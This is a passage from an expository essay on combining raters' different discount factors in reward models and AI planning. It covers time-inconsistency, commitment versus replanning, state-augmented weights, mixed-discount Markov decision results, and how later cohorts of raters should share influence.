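In *Monotone Additive Statistics*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) find a way to combine different discount rates that both respects unanimity and is stationary. The method applies to choices between single rewards that arrive at uncertain dates, such as a repair that a builder may finish early or late. It requires that people agree on how good each reward is and differ only in patience.

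For each person, the method finds the certain date that is as good as the gamble. If T is the random arrival date and person i discounts at rate rᵢ, that date is

Kᵢ(T) = −(1/rᵢ) · ln E[e^(−rᵢT)]

where E stands for the average over possible dates. The group then averages these dates, using fixed weights. Delaying everything by a day adds exactly one day to everyone's date and to the average, so the group's ranking does not change. When a reward arrives at a known date, the group simply discounts at a constant rate. For Constantine and Patience with equal weights, the daily factor is about 0.71.

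Mu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every stationary rule for such choices that respects unanimity has this form. Such a rule departs from expected utility, which matters when the agent learns something along the way. Suppose the household has to choose between a builder who will certainly finish in 1.8 days and one who is equally likely to finish today or in ten days.

| Arrival of the finished repair | Constantine's date | Patience's date | Average |
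|---|---|---|---|
| Certain builder | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Risky builder | 1.00 | 2.65 | 1.82 |
| Certain builder on heads, ten days on tails | 2.80 | 4.24 | 3.52 |
| Risky builder on heads, ten days on tails | 2.00 | 4.96 | 3.48 |

The household slightly prefers the certain builder. If it must choose before a coin toss, and tails means the repair will take ten days with either builder, it prefers the risky one. If the coin then lands heads, the household faces the original choice again and wants to switch to the certain builder. So its preferences no longer reverse just because time passes, but they can reverse when it learns new information.

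### People's preferences or an ethical standard

All these methods start from what people think about the future. Economists have long disagreed about whether public policy should do so. They usually split the discount rate for money, r, into two parts:

r = ρ + ηg

The Ramsey rule sets the discount rate at ρ + ηg, where ρ is pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. A reward model needs only ρ if its scores already measure how good outcomes are, but it also needs ηg if its scores measure money.

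Some take the rate from markets, arguing that interest rates reflect people's own choices, while others choose ρ and η on ethical grounds. Philosophers and economists including Henry Sidgwick and Frank Ramsey argued that every generation should count equally, which would make ρ zero. The dispute became prominent after Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate policy for the British government. Chambers and Echenique quote the economist Hal Varian, who contrasted Stern's rate of 0.1% with the 3% that William Nordhaus preferred. A benefit a century away keeps about 90% of its value at a rate of 0.1% and about 5% at a rate of 3%.

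Nordhaus objected that Stern was imposing an ethical view on everyone else. Defenders of the ethical approach reply that market rates are a poor guide to what people want for the distant future. Millner cites an argument by Gollier and Hammitt that markets offer no safe assets lasting beyond 20 or 30 years, so no interest rate exists for longer periods. People not yet born also do not trade in these markets.

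The charge of paternalism is strongest when the impatient person is also the one who bears the consequences. If Bob would rather have an outing now than a better one next year, and nobody else is affected, an assistant has little reason to overrule him. The charge is weaker when his impatience leaves Alice with a leaking roof. Some philosophers and economists would object to treating the two cases differently. *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?* argues that pure time preference must be the same within and between generations to avoid very counterintuitive results, and that zero is a plausible value for both.

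Surveys show that experts disagree about the discount rate. In Weitzman's 2001 survey, the average recommended rate for climate projects was 3.96%, with a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points. Weitzman also asked 50 leading economists, to see whether the most distinguished ones agreed. According to Chambers and Echenique, they disagreed slightly more, with an average of 4.09% and a standard deviation of 3.07 points.

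In a survey published in 2018, Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje asked experts about pure time preference alone. Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018) quotes the main results. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. The mean corresponds to a yearly discount factor of about 0.989. These answers are not directly comparable with Weitzman's, because a rate for climate projects normally includes growth too. With η = 1 and growth of 2%, a pure time preference of 0.5% gives a rate of 2.5%.

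Most of the experts thought that both ethical considerations and market evidence should inform the rate, but they gave more weight to ethical considerations. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, suggest accepting that some of the ethical disagreements will never go away and combining the competing theories.

A discount factor of 0.989 or more is higher than Alice's and Bob's, so it would meet Feng and Ke's condition for the two of them. Feng and Ke conclude that a near-zero discount rate is justifiable, because tastes generally differ and a large population is likely to include some very patient people. People's own preferences therefore give the ethical camp some support, but only if future people's preferences count too.

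Economists also disagree about what a low discount rate implies for people alive today. Buhai (2026), in *When Does Social Discounting Favor the Young?*, shows that a planner with a lower discount rate than the market's does not necessarily favour the young over the old when people differ in more than age. Suppose an extra dollar has a social value of 6 if it goes to an old person, 8 if it goes to one young person, and 4 if it goes to another young person who needs it less. Whether the young come first then depends on which young person is compared with the old one, and the discount rate does not determine that.

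### Not discounting at all

If an assistant will affect a household for a known, limited time, a discount factor of 1 causes no mathematical difficulty because the developer can add up the benefits. Over an infinite horizon, these totals are usually infinite, so the developer needs another way to compare plans.

Two requirements seem natural. Strict Pareto requires a plan to rank higher than another if it is better on at least one date and worse on none. Equal treatment requires that swapping the benefits of different dates make no difference. The conflict between them is easiest to see if equal treatment also covers rearranging all the dates at once. Consider a plan that brings 1 unit of benefit every other day forever and nothing in between. Adding 1 unit on one of the empty days makes the plan better by strict Pareto. But both plans have infinitely many days with 1 unit and infinitely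 many with none, so one is a rearrangement of the other, and equal treatment ranks them equally.

Allowing only finitely many swaps removes this simple contradiction, but not the underlying problem. Dong-Xuan and Bich trace the conflict between the two requirements through a series of papers beginning with Peter Diamond's in 1965. One of these, by Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra, shows that no objective that gives every plan a numerical score can satisfy both requirements. Since a reward objective assigns such scores, it has to compromise on one of the requirements. According to Hayashi and Lombardi, Kenneth Arrow similarly accepted discounting because he thought the other standard assumptions led to a contradiction without it.

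Several undiscounted criteria are available. They differ, for example, in how they value a repair with a one-time loss of 20 units and a gain of 1 unit every day after that, forever.

| Criterion | When to do the repair |
|---|---|
| Discounted sum, factor 0.9 | Never, because the benefits are worth only 9 |
| Discounted sum, factor 0.96 | Today, because the benefits are worth 24 |
| Overtaking | Today |
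| Long-run average | Any day |
| Discounted sum (0.9) plus the long-run limit | Always one day later |

The overtaking criterion ranks one plan above another if the first plan's running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. Repairing the roof today instead of tomorrow puts the household 1 unit ahead permanently. The criterion cannot rank two plans if the lead keeps changing. For example, if one plan brings 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and the other brings 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, the lead changes every day.

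The long-run average divides the total over the first T days by T and lets T grow. Reinforcement learning researchers use a version of it, the average-reward objective, for tasks without a natural end. The long-run average treats all dates equally, and Dong-Xuan and Bich credit Pivato (2022) with working out the axioms behind it. But it ignores anything that happens in a limited period, even a thousand years of hardship at the start. The repair raises the average by 1 whether the household does it today or in ten years. An agent that replans every day therefore never has a reason to start, and if it keeps putting the repair off, the average never rises.

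For some plans, the average does not exist. If a benefit of 1 per day lasts for one day, stops for 10, returns for 100, stops for 1,000 and so on, the average keeps swinging between about 0.09 and 0.91. Banach-Mazur limits can extend the average to such cases, and they give a plan the same value after a delay of one day, but they still give no weight to any finite stretch of time.

In the 1990s, the economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a compromise criterion that adds a discounted sum, which gives weight to the present, to a term that depends only on the distant future, such as the level that daily benefits approach in the limit. Neither the present nor the distant future alone then determines the ranking. However, the criterion gives no best date for the repair. With a discount factor of 0.9, the repair lowers the discounted sum by 11 units, as valued on the day it happens, so delaying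 it makes the loss smaller in today's terms. The repair raises the limit by 1 unit whenever it happens. Waiting one more day is therefore always better, but never making the repair loses the higher limit.

This is the same problem of mixed discount factors. Delay does not change the limit, so that term acts like a rater with a discount factor of 1, while the other acts like a rater with a factor of 0.9. With fixed weights, combining them produces reversals, as it does for Constantine and Patience.

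If the benefits may end, a developer can avoid these difficulties by basing the discount factor on that risk instead of on anyone's impatience. Hayashi and Lombardi mention an "extinction discounting rule", which the Stern review advocated for humanity as a whole. If a benefit has a 5% chance each year of ending permanently, its chance of lasting t years is 0.95ᵗ. Adding up the expected benefits without any time preference then gives the same result as a discount factor of 0.95. Alice and Bob could accept that number even if they never agreed about patience, because it is a forecast that evidence can improve. The forecast has to be about how long the benefits last, not how long the software is used, since a repaired roof will still keep out the rain after the household has replaced its assistant.

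## How an agent plans under mixed discount factors

Suppose a developer keeps the raters' different discount factors and adds up their valuations with equal weights, knowing that this objective will sometimes reverse its own plans. The developer still has to decide how an agent should act on it. There are three main options:

- **Replanning.** At every step the agent finds the plan that looks best now, takes its first action and then starts again.
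- **Commitment.** The agent finds the best plan at the start and carries it out, whatever later valuations favour.
- **Equilibrium planning.** At every step the agent takes the best action available, given what it will actually do later.

The economist Robert Strotz proposed the third option in the mid-1950s and called it consistent planning. In *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates*, Deng, Yu and Zhang (2023) describe it as a game between the decision maker and their future selves. The present self considers only plans that no later self will overturn.

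### One problem, three outcomes

Constantine and Patience have daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, respectively, and can accept one of three offers. The table gives the average of their valuations.

| Offer | Value on Monday | Value on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 units on Monday | 6.6 | |
| 10 units on Tuesday | 6.5 | 10 |
| 15 units on Wednesday | 6.675 | 9.75 |

An agent that replans turns down Monday's offer, intending to wait for Wednesday's, but on Tuesday it takes the 10 units instead, which it had ranked last on Monday. An agent that commits waits until Wednesday and gets the option it ranked first on Monday. An equilibrium planner works backwards from Tuesday's choice. Since it would take the 10 units on Tuesday, it would never get to Wednesday's offer, so it takes the 6.6 units on Monday, when Tuesday's 10 units are worth only 6.5 to it.

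Foresight doesn't always help, though. Suppose there is also an offer of 4.4 units on Sunday. The equilibrium planner predicts that it would otherwise take Monday's 6.6 units, which are worth only 4.29 on Sunday, so it takes the 4.4. The replanning agent still ends up with Tuesday's 10 units, which are worth 4.45 on Sunday, slightly more than the equilibrium planner gets.

These losses are small, but they are larger in the hotel example from Bahmani and colleagues. Alice's yearly discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, and they can expand their hotel in any year or never. Values are in millions of dollars.

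| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

An agent that commits to a plan expands after two years, but one that replans every year always decides to wait two more, so it never expands. An agent that uses equilibrium planning also never expands. Expanding at once has the lowest total in the table, so the agent always prefers to wait, even when it predicts that the expansion will never happen.

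A problem can also have several equilibria. In the earlier example of work and play, playing every day is an equilibrium, because a day of play is worth more than a day of work and does not affect what happens later. But the agent could also follow the rule "work if I have always worked, and otherwise play forever". Working every day is then an equilibrium too, because one day of play would reduce the total from 3 to 1. The theory does not determine which rule the agent will follow.

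Deng and colleagues study this problem for a group deciding when to stop, for instance when to sell an asset whose price moves at random. They start from any stopping rule and repeatedly improve it, assuming that later selves will follow the current version, until no self wants to change it. This always leads to an equilibrium, but which one can depend on the starting rule. Under some conditions one equilibrium is best whatever the current price, but in other examples none is.

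Whether a simple equilibrium exists can depend on how a group combines its members' valuations. In *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates*, Cao, Guan and colleagues (2026) consider a firm whose shareholders differ in patience. They look for an equilibrium in which the firm pays out any cash above a fixed threshold. If the firm takes a weighted sum of the shareholders' valuations, exactly one threshold gives such an equilibrium, and in their numerical examples it rises with the share of patient shareholders. If the firm takes the logarithm of each valuation before summing, which gives more weight to the lowest ones, no such equilibrium exists.

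Equilibrium planning makes most sense when nothing can hold the later decision maker to the original plan, as with a person or a government. A developer can more easily hold software to a plan by storing the original objective and having the agent keep using it. I would therefore make commitment the default for an AI system, although it leaves impatient raters with less and less influence.

### Freezing the reward

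Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, asks how to resolve the inconsistency of a person with two sources of reward, a long-term one whose value fades slowly with delay and a short-term one whose value fades quickly. The person applies both discount factors afresh at every step, so short-term temptations keep disrupting their long-term plans. This is mathematically the same problem as serving two raters.

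The most obvious solution is commitment, which means freezing the reward so that the person keeps using today's valuation of future dates. Armstrong points out that this soon amounts to ignoring the short-term reward. With the discount factors from the work-and-play example, 0.9 and 0.5, the short-term reward has about 0.3% of its original relative weight after ten steps.

Armstrong also considers giving both rewards the same discount factor. This makes the person consistent but can give short-term pleasures far too much weight in long-term plans. In the work-and-play example, play earns 0.5 a day and work 0.3, so the best plan under any shared factor is to play forever.

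A third possibility is to look at how the person usually lives and design a new reward that produces a similar mixture of work and indulgence more efficiently. This seems reasonable for someone who regards their indulgences as part of who they are. It works less well if the inconsistency has already shaped their life, because the new reward would encourage someone who has put off work every day to keep doing so.

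In a reply to Armstrong, Vanessa Kosoy argues that freezing is correct almost by definition. An agent that designs a successor today will judge the design by today's utility function, so it will want the successor to follow that function. This explains why today's agent would choose to freeze its reward, but it does not show that the first day's weights should apply on every later day, because tomorrow's agent could use the same argument to freeze a different reward.

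### Why one Markov reward cannot express the committed plan

A developer might hope to find a single reward and discount factor that lead to the committed plan without any extra machinery. The hotel shows why this fails. Let the agent receive a reward r for each year in which it leaves the hotel alone, and let E be the total value of expanding immediately. With a discount factor γ below 1, never expanding is worth N = r/(1 − γ), and expanding after k years is worth

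N + γᵏ(E − N)

As k grows, this value moves steadily from E towards N. The best plan is to expand at once if E is larger, and never to expand if N is larger. If they are equal, every plan is equally good. No choice of r, E and γ makes waiting exactly two years better than every other plan.

The sum of Alice's and Bob's valuations contains two different powers:

13.5 + 2 · (2/3)ᵏ − 2.5 · (1/3)ᵏ

The negative term shrinks faster than the positive one, so the total can rise at first and then fall, peaking at k = 2.

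More generally, when the reward is Markov and the discount factor is constant, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. The unexpanded hotel is in the same state every year, so such a policy must either expand immediately or never. Randomising helps a little. Leaving the hotel alone with probability 3/4 each year gives an expected total of 13.67, which is better than never expanding but below 14.11. To follow the committed plan, the agent needs to know how long it has already waited.

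### Storing the weights in the state

Pitis adds this information to the state. The agent stores one number yᵢ for each rater i, alongside the rater's fixed starting weight wᵢ. The method has four steps:

1. Set every yᵢ to 1.
2. When the agent takes action a in state s, give it the pooled reward Σᵢ wᵢyᵢRᵢ(s, a), where Rᵢ is rater i's own reward.
3. Multiply each yᵢ by γᵢ/γ_Σ, the rater's discount factor divided by the pooled one.
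4. Repeat from step 2, discounting the pooled rewards by γ_Σ.

If the discount factors are constant, yᵢ equals (γᵢ/γ_Σ)ᵗ after t steps. The pooled discounting multiplies the reward by γ_Σᵗ, which cancels the denominator and leaves wᵢγᵢᵗRᵢ. This is what the reward contributed to the original sum, so the agent still maximises its original objective. The reward is now Markov, because the expanded state contains everything needed to calculate it.

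For the hotel, let γ_Σ be 2/3, so that Alice's number stays at 1 and Bob's halves every year. The last three columns give each choice's weighted total, as valued in that year.

| Year | Bob's number | Expand now | Wait one year | Wait two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 13.00 | 14.00 | 14.11 |
| Second | 0.5 | 12.00 | 12.17 | 12.00 |
| Third | 0.25 | 11.50 | 11.25 | 10.94 |

The agent waits twice and then expands, without ever having to look up its original plan.

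The choice of γ_Σ does not affect the plan, but it can affect how large the numbers get. If γ_Σ is the highest discount factor, they stay between 0 and 1. If γ_Σ were 1/3, Alice's number would double every year, and a neural network might perform poorly on inputs that grow without limit.

Storing the agent's whole history instead would take far more resources. With 10 states and 2 actions, Pitis's upper estimate for the number of histories of length 20 is 12²⁰, or about 4 × 10²¹. When every discount factor is constant, storing only the step number is enough.

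### Policies that settle down

The mathematics of planning with several discount factors is older than its use in AI. In their handbook chapter *Mixed Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz trace the first papers on mixed objectives to 1982, when one group used such an objective to manage the road surfaces of an entire state. Several discount factors can arise even when no one disagrees about patience. If a company's manufacturing and computing costs fall by different percentages each year, its total cost is a sum of terms that shrink at different rates.

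Feinberg and Shwartz proved the main results in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994). Policies that depend only on the current state can fall short of the best value by a fixed amount, even if they randomise and the problem has finitely many states and actions. But every finite problem has an optimal policy that depends only on the state and the step number, does not randomise, and stops changing after finitely many steps. The paper also gives an algorithm for finding one.

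The policy stops changing because the most patient rater eventually outweighs everyone else. In a finite problem, any action this rater considers worse than the best one is worse by at least some minimum amount. Once the other raters' combined weight is small enough, nothing they could gain makes up for that loss. From then on, the agent follows the most patient rater's preferences and uses the next most patient rater's to break ties. In the hotel example, this starts in the third year.

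The agent settles into a fixed policy only if every discount factor is below 1. Feinberg and Shwartz report that an objective combining a discounted sum with a long-run average may have no optimal policy. The earlier roof repair example has none because waiting one more day is always better.

A developer may instead want to guarantee each rater a minimum reward rather than maximise a total. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995) shows that if any policy meets the constraints, there is an optimal one that still follows a fixed, non-random rule after finitely many steps. It may have to randomise before then, but this adds no more actions in total than there are constraints.

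Suppose the agent must do as well as possible for Alice while giving Bob at least $4 million. Bob gets less than that if the agent expands after one year and more if it expands after two. The best policy is to wait a year, then expand with 40% probability and otherwise wait one more year. Bob then gets exactly $4 million and Alice gets $10.07 million, compared with $9.89 million if the agent always waited two years. The problem has one constraint, and the agent randomises at only one point. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* (1999) gives a practical algorithm for problems of this form, which minimise one discounted cost while keeping another within a limit.

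### The cost of finding the best strategy

Bahmani and colleagues ask how much computation is needed to maximise the sum of several people's discounted returns. They prove that a strategy that counts steps and never randomises is always enough. They also give an algorithm for finding it:

1. Solve the problem for the most patient person alone. Keep all of this person's optimal actions, choose among them for the next most patient person, and continue through the group. This gives the long-run strategy.
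2. For every other action, calculate how much each person would gain or lose if the agent took it once and then returned to the long-run strategy. After j steps, multiply each person's gain or loss by their discount factor to the power j.
3. Look ahead until no such departure can raise the total, now or later.
4. Work backwards from that point to find the best action at each earlier step.

For the hotel, the long-run strategy is Alice's, which is to expand at once. Departing from it means waiting another year.

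| Year | Bob's gain from waiting | Alice's loss | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.67 | 0.67 | +1.00 |
| Second | 0.56 | 0.44 | +0.11 |
| Third | 0.19 | 0.30 | −0.11 |

The agent therefore waits for two years. Adding the two gains to the 13 from expanding at once gives 14.11.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) as long as the discount factors are not too close together. Bob's gain from waiting starts at 2.5 times Alice's loss, and this ratio halves every year because his discount factor is half of hers. If the factors were almost equal, the ratio would barely change each year. For example, the algorithm has to look 762 steps ahead when the factors are 10/19 and 11/21 (about 0.526 and 0.524), and 120,324 steps ahead when they are 100/199 and 101/201, which differ by about 0.000025.

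This is unlikely to be a serious obstacle for reward models. Nobody can measure a rater's discount factor to five decimal places, and if a developer rounds two raters' factors to the same value, the algorithm can add their rewards together and treat them as one rater.

Bahmani and colleagues prove that planning is harder when the agent can use only strategies that ignore the step number. Deciding whether such a strategy can reach a given total is NP-hard, even with two people who receive identical rewards, so almost certainly no efficient method works in every case.

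The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a planning problem. The agent can reach the same state after two steps or three, and must then choose between losing 1 unit now to gain 1 at every later step, and gaining 1 now but losing 1 at every later step. The patient person, with a discount factor of 0.54, prefers the first option, and the impatient person, with a discount factor of 0.4, prefers the second. The sum of their discounted rewards is higher under the impatient person's option after two steps and under the patient person's after three. An agent that counts steps can take the better option each time, but one that doesn't must make a single choice per state, and finding a set of choices that works on every path amounts to solving the puzzle.

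In tests on randomly generated problems with two people, the counting algorithm's running time grew in proportion to the number of states, up to 2,000. With 30 states, it took about 0.3 seconds when one discount factor was 1.32 times the other, and about 0.01 seconds when it was 16 times the other. In all of these problems, the rewards and the probabilities of each action's outcomes were known, whereas an agent in the real world usually has to learn both.

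### Learning from experience

Fedus and colleagues made the first well-known attempt to bring hyperbolic discounting into deep reinforcement learning in 2019. They used the fact that a hyperbolic discount function is a weighted average of exponential ones. As Moghimi and colleagues describe it, the agent learns a separate value for each action under several exponential discount factors, each of which corresponds to a rater. It then adds up these values with fixed weights and takes the action with the highest total.

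This agent replans because the weights are the same at every step. Schultheis and colleagues objected in 2022 that the best policy for a hyperbolic objective must depend on how much time has passed, and Fedus and colleagues' policy does not. Moghimi and colleagues add that this policy isn't guaranteed to be optimal for any single, fixed objective.

Their own method, published in 2026, gives the agent the step number and shifts the weights by Millner and Heal's rule, with the agent's several discount factors in place of raters. The agent estimates all of its values for the policy it will actually follow, because adding up what each rater could get separately would overestimate the total. In the hotel example, that sum would be 11 for Alice plus 4.5 for Bob, or 15.5, which no plan can achieve.

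Moghimi and colleagues tested the method on 50 Atari games, using ten discount factors to approximate a hyperbolic function with k = 0.05. They trained each agent three times per game, for 10 million steps each time, and compared average scores.

| Compared with | Games in which the new agent scored higher | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| Fixed weights, with the step number as an input | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
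| Ten discount factors, acting only on the largest | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |
| One discount factor of 0.99 | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |

The second row is the fairest test of the changing weights, because both agents received the step number. The mean improvement there was 15.7%, compared with 39.9% when the fixed-weight agent did not receive it. Much of the advantage over the original method therefore seems to come from the step number alone. Neither agent in the last two rows received it.

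The scores are also an indirect measure of consistency. A game score counts early and late points equally, while a hyperbolic objective gives later points less weight. The new agent becomes more patient as the weights shift, which could raise its score even if keeping to a plan had no value in itself.

A smaller experiment shows more directly how the discount function changes a plan. A simulated investor can pay for one goal halfway through a 30-period problem and for another, worth twice as much, at the end. Trained with a discount factor of 0.99, the investor paid for the early goal 27.5% of the time and the late one 69.8% of the time. With hyperbolic discounting, the figures were 43.8% and 58.7%.

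In both experiments, every discount factor applies to the same rewards. Raters who want different things would each need their own reward estimate, and the agent would have to combine these estimates using weights that change over time. Neither experiment tests this or uses a reward model trained on people's judgements.

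## Whose judgements govern a long deployment

The planning methods so far assume a fixed group of raters, but a system can remain in use after that group has left. Suppose Alice and Bob sell their house after five years, and the new owners, Carol and Dan, inherit a household assistant that still follows Alice and Bob's pooled objective. If the weights in that objective have been shifting, Alice (with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 to Bob's 0.5) now has 95% of the influence over the assistant.

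The developer can keep the original objective or refit it by collecting labels from the current owners and applying the same weighting rule to those labels. Raters whose labels the developer uses at the same time form a cohort. Refitting gives Carol and Dan a say, which they lack under the original objective, but it risks disrupting the first cohort's unfinished plans.

The risk exists even if each new cohort is as patient as the last. In the hotel example, two owners with yearly discount factors of 2/3 and 1/3 did best by waiting two years and then expanding. If the hotel changes hands every year and each new pair of owners has the same discount factors, each pair plans to wait two years and the hotel never expands. If it changes hands every five years, the first pair expands it after two years. The outcome therefore depends on whether a plan finishes before the reward model is next refitted.

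Cohorts usually differ in more than their dates, which strengthens the case for refitting. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that a set of responses reflecting a population's range of views at one date may not do so later.

### Control by the first cohort

The objection to keeping the first objective is old in economics. Ferejohn and Page (1978), in *On the foundations of intertemporal choice*, treated each period as a generation with its own preferences and asked which rules could combine them. They added a stationarity condition to Arrow's conditions over an infinite future and found that the first generation becomes a dictator. They concluded that discounting fails a test of fairness.

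*Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice* proves that no rule meets both Arrow's conditions and the paper's version of stationarity. Under a modified version of stationarity, the only possible rule consults the generations in chronological order. The second generation decides only between options that the first ranks equally, the third only where the first two are both indifferent, and so on. Carol and Dan could choose the colour of the front door only if Alice and Bob had no preference about it.

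Pitis remarks that time consistency in a sense means control by the first period, since the first plan stands. One response is to give every generation positive weight in the objective from the start. With infinitely many generations, this helps only to a limited extent, because the weights must add up to a finite total and so must shrink towards zero. Suppose the first generation has a weight of 0.1, each later one has nine tenths of the weight before it, and every generation's utility lies between 0 and 1. The generations after the 44th together have less than 1% of the total weight. If the first 44 favour a plan by 0.01 in the weighted total, later generations' preferences cannot change the result.

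These results assume an endless future. A developer who expects ten cohorts could give each a tenth of the weight without contradicting the theorems. In practice, though, nine of the ten cohorts haven't labelled anything yet, so the developer would have to guess what they will want.

### The oil deposit

Millner and Heal defend shifting weights with the case of twins who share an inheritance, but they limit that defence to a fixed group. They use a second case to show how successive groups differ. A nation discovers an oil deposit large enough to pay for public goods over many generations, and these goods benefit all citizens equally. Some citizens are avaricious, meaning they discount later generations heavily, and others are benevolent. The citizens alive in each period decide how much oil to extract.

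Suppose half the citizens in every generation have a discount factor of 0.5 per generation and half have 0.8, like Constantine and Patience. Part of the oil deposit is worth 10 units if the second generation extracts it and 15 if the third does. The first generation plans to leave that part for the third, but the second extracts it.

This reversal has the same arithmetic as the household's, but it is harder to call unfair. Ada, the impatient twin, had already spent her half when the planner divided the money again. The avaricious citizens of the second generation have received nothing yet, and keeping to the first generation's plan would bind them to a decision that other people made and they never agreed to.

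Millner and Heal describe two ways to handle the deposit. The first adds up the lifetime well-being of everyone who will ever live, with a chosen weight for each person. It is time consistent, but it requires the living to set aside their own views about how much later generations matter. In the second, each generation weighs its members' opinions afresh. This method is time invariant as long as the mix of opinions stays the same. Millner and Heal predict that real governments will behave in the second way, but they say they are not arguing that governments should. A developer therefore cannot cite the oil case as a moral defence of refitting.

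The two approaches also need different information from raters. A discount factor describes how a person values their own later benefits in the first approach, and their opinion about benefits to other people in the second. If a rater prefers saving for the roof to a holiday, their label could express either, depending on whether they expect to live under that roof.

Alice and Bob resemble the twins while they both own the house, and the case for holding them to a joint plan is fairly strong. An assistant that serves a city for decades is closer to the oil deposit. Paid raters who will never use the system fit neither case because they bear none of the consequences. Their claim to control it depends on how well they represent the people who bear those consequences.

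### Resetting the weights

Pitis proposes two compromises between the first cohort and later ones. Both rely on the fact that a cohort that discounts the future cares little about what happens far ahead. In the example of work and play, the agent's best plan by its first-day valuation was to play once and then work forever, which was worth 3.20, compared with 3.00 for working every day. If the agent plays once and then works for 30 days, the first cohort already gets 3.09, whatever happens afterwards.

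The simpler compromise is N-step commitment, in which the agent shifts its weights for N steps, then resets them to their starting values and repeats. In the example, it plays on the first day of every block of N days and works on the others. The values below use the first day's valuation and are calculated directly from Pitis's numbers.

| Steps between resets | Value to the first cohort |
|---|---|
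| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 3.04 |
| 30 | 3.19 |
| Never | 3.20 |

Resetting every day is the same as keeping the weights fixed, and it produces endless play. Resetting every 30 days leaves the first cohort almost as well off and gives each later cohort the same control over its own 30 days.

The result depends on the work objective's discount factor of 0.9. With that factor, only 4% of a permanent benefit's value arrives after the first 30 steps, compared with 74% with a factor of 0.99. A more patient cohort therefore has much more to lose from a reset, and a developer would have to make the blocks much longer to protect the cohort's plans.

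### Gradually discounting past raters

The second compromise, historical discounting, has no sudden resets. The agent stores one number yᵢ for each objective, as in the earlier method of keeping the weights in the state, and updates it after every step:

yᵢ ← η · [yᵢ · γᵢ/γ_Σ] + (1 − η) · wᵢ

The part in square brackets is the ordinary shifting weight, where γᵢ is the objective's own discount factor and γ_Σ is the pooled one. The current cohort gives the objective weight wᵢ, and η (eta), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much past influence carries over at each step. If η = 1, the first cohort's plan stands forever, and if η = 0, only the current cohort counts. In between, every past cohort keeps some influence, but older ones have less.

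Pitis illustrates the effect with preferences that change. Over the first ten steps, a wish for occasional play replaces the wish to play every day. Occasional play has a discount factor of 0.9 and earns 0.5 only if the agent has not played in the previous nine steps. The value of work does not change. In the table, the plans and the first cohort's values come from Pitis. The last column applies the same numbers to the cohort at step 10, when the change is complete.

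| η | Resulting plan | Value to the first cohort | Value to the cohort at step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 | 3.20 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.105 | 3.18 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.198 | 3.00 |
| 1 | Play once, then work forever | 3.200 | 3.00 |

An η of 0.9 seems a good compromise. The first cohort gets 97% of its maximum, and the later cohort loses only 0.02 compared with having full control from the start. Raising η to 0.98 adds less than 0.1 for the first cohort, while the later cohort waits another 41 steps for its first day of play and gets almost nothing from it.

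The choice of pooled discount factor γ_Σ matters as well as η. When weights only shift, γ_Σ has no effect on the agent's plans. It does affect them under the new formula, which adds today's weights to weights carried over from earlier dates, because γ_Σ determines how the two compare. Suppose η is 0.9 and every cohort resembles Constantine and Patience, with the two weighted equally.

| γ_Σ | Constantine's long-run share of the weight |
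|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 0.8 | 19% |
| 0.65 | Shrinks towards zero |

In the last row, Patience's number grows by more than a tenth at every step, so the equal weights given to each new cohort make less difference than the last. A developer could adopt historical discounting to protect later impatient raters and still end up ignoring them. The choice of γ_Σ, which Pitis leaves open, therefore determines how much power each cohort has.

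Pitis also considers treating all dates alike by choosing the fixed policy with the best average value over time. In the work example, this means working every day. But playing once at the start would make the first cohort better off without making anyone later worse off.

### Satisfying different people at different times

A weighted sum sets how much each person's valuation counts in every decision. A system that makes many decisions can also favour different people in different ones, which Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) call temporal pluralism in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*. In their example, an AI assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has eaten at their favourite kind of place. The score for the whole sequence is the product of these counts, a measure known as Nash welfare.

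Suppose each friend likes a different cuisine and the group goes out twenty times.

| Favourite dinners after ten | Favourite dinners after twenty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 32,768 |
| 4, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 12,288 |
| 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 4, 3, 3 | 0 |

The first two sequences end with the same totals, but three friends have to wait in the second, so it scores less. In the third, three friends have had nothing by the first check, so the score stays at zero whatever happens later. Checking too often is also a problem. After one dinner, four of the five friends always have a count of zero, so including that check would make the product zero for every sequence.

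The scoring method comes from *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023), which begins with an example about vaccines. One plan ships 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months and then the same to country B. Another ships 10,000 a month to each for four months. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses, but under the first plan B's citizens spend two months unprotected. Judging fairness therefore requires some record of the past, which an agent that sees only the current state lacks.

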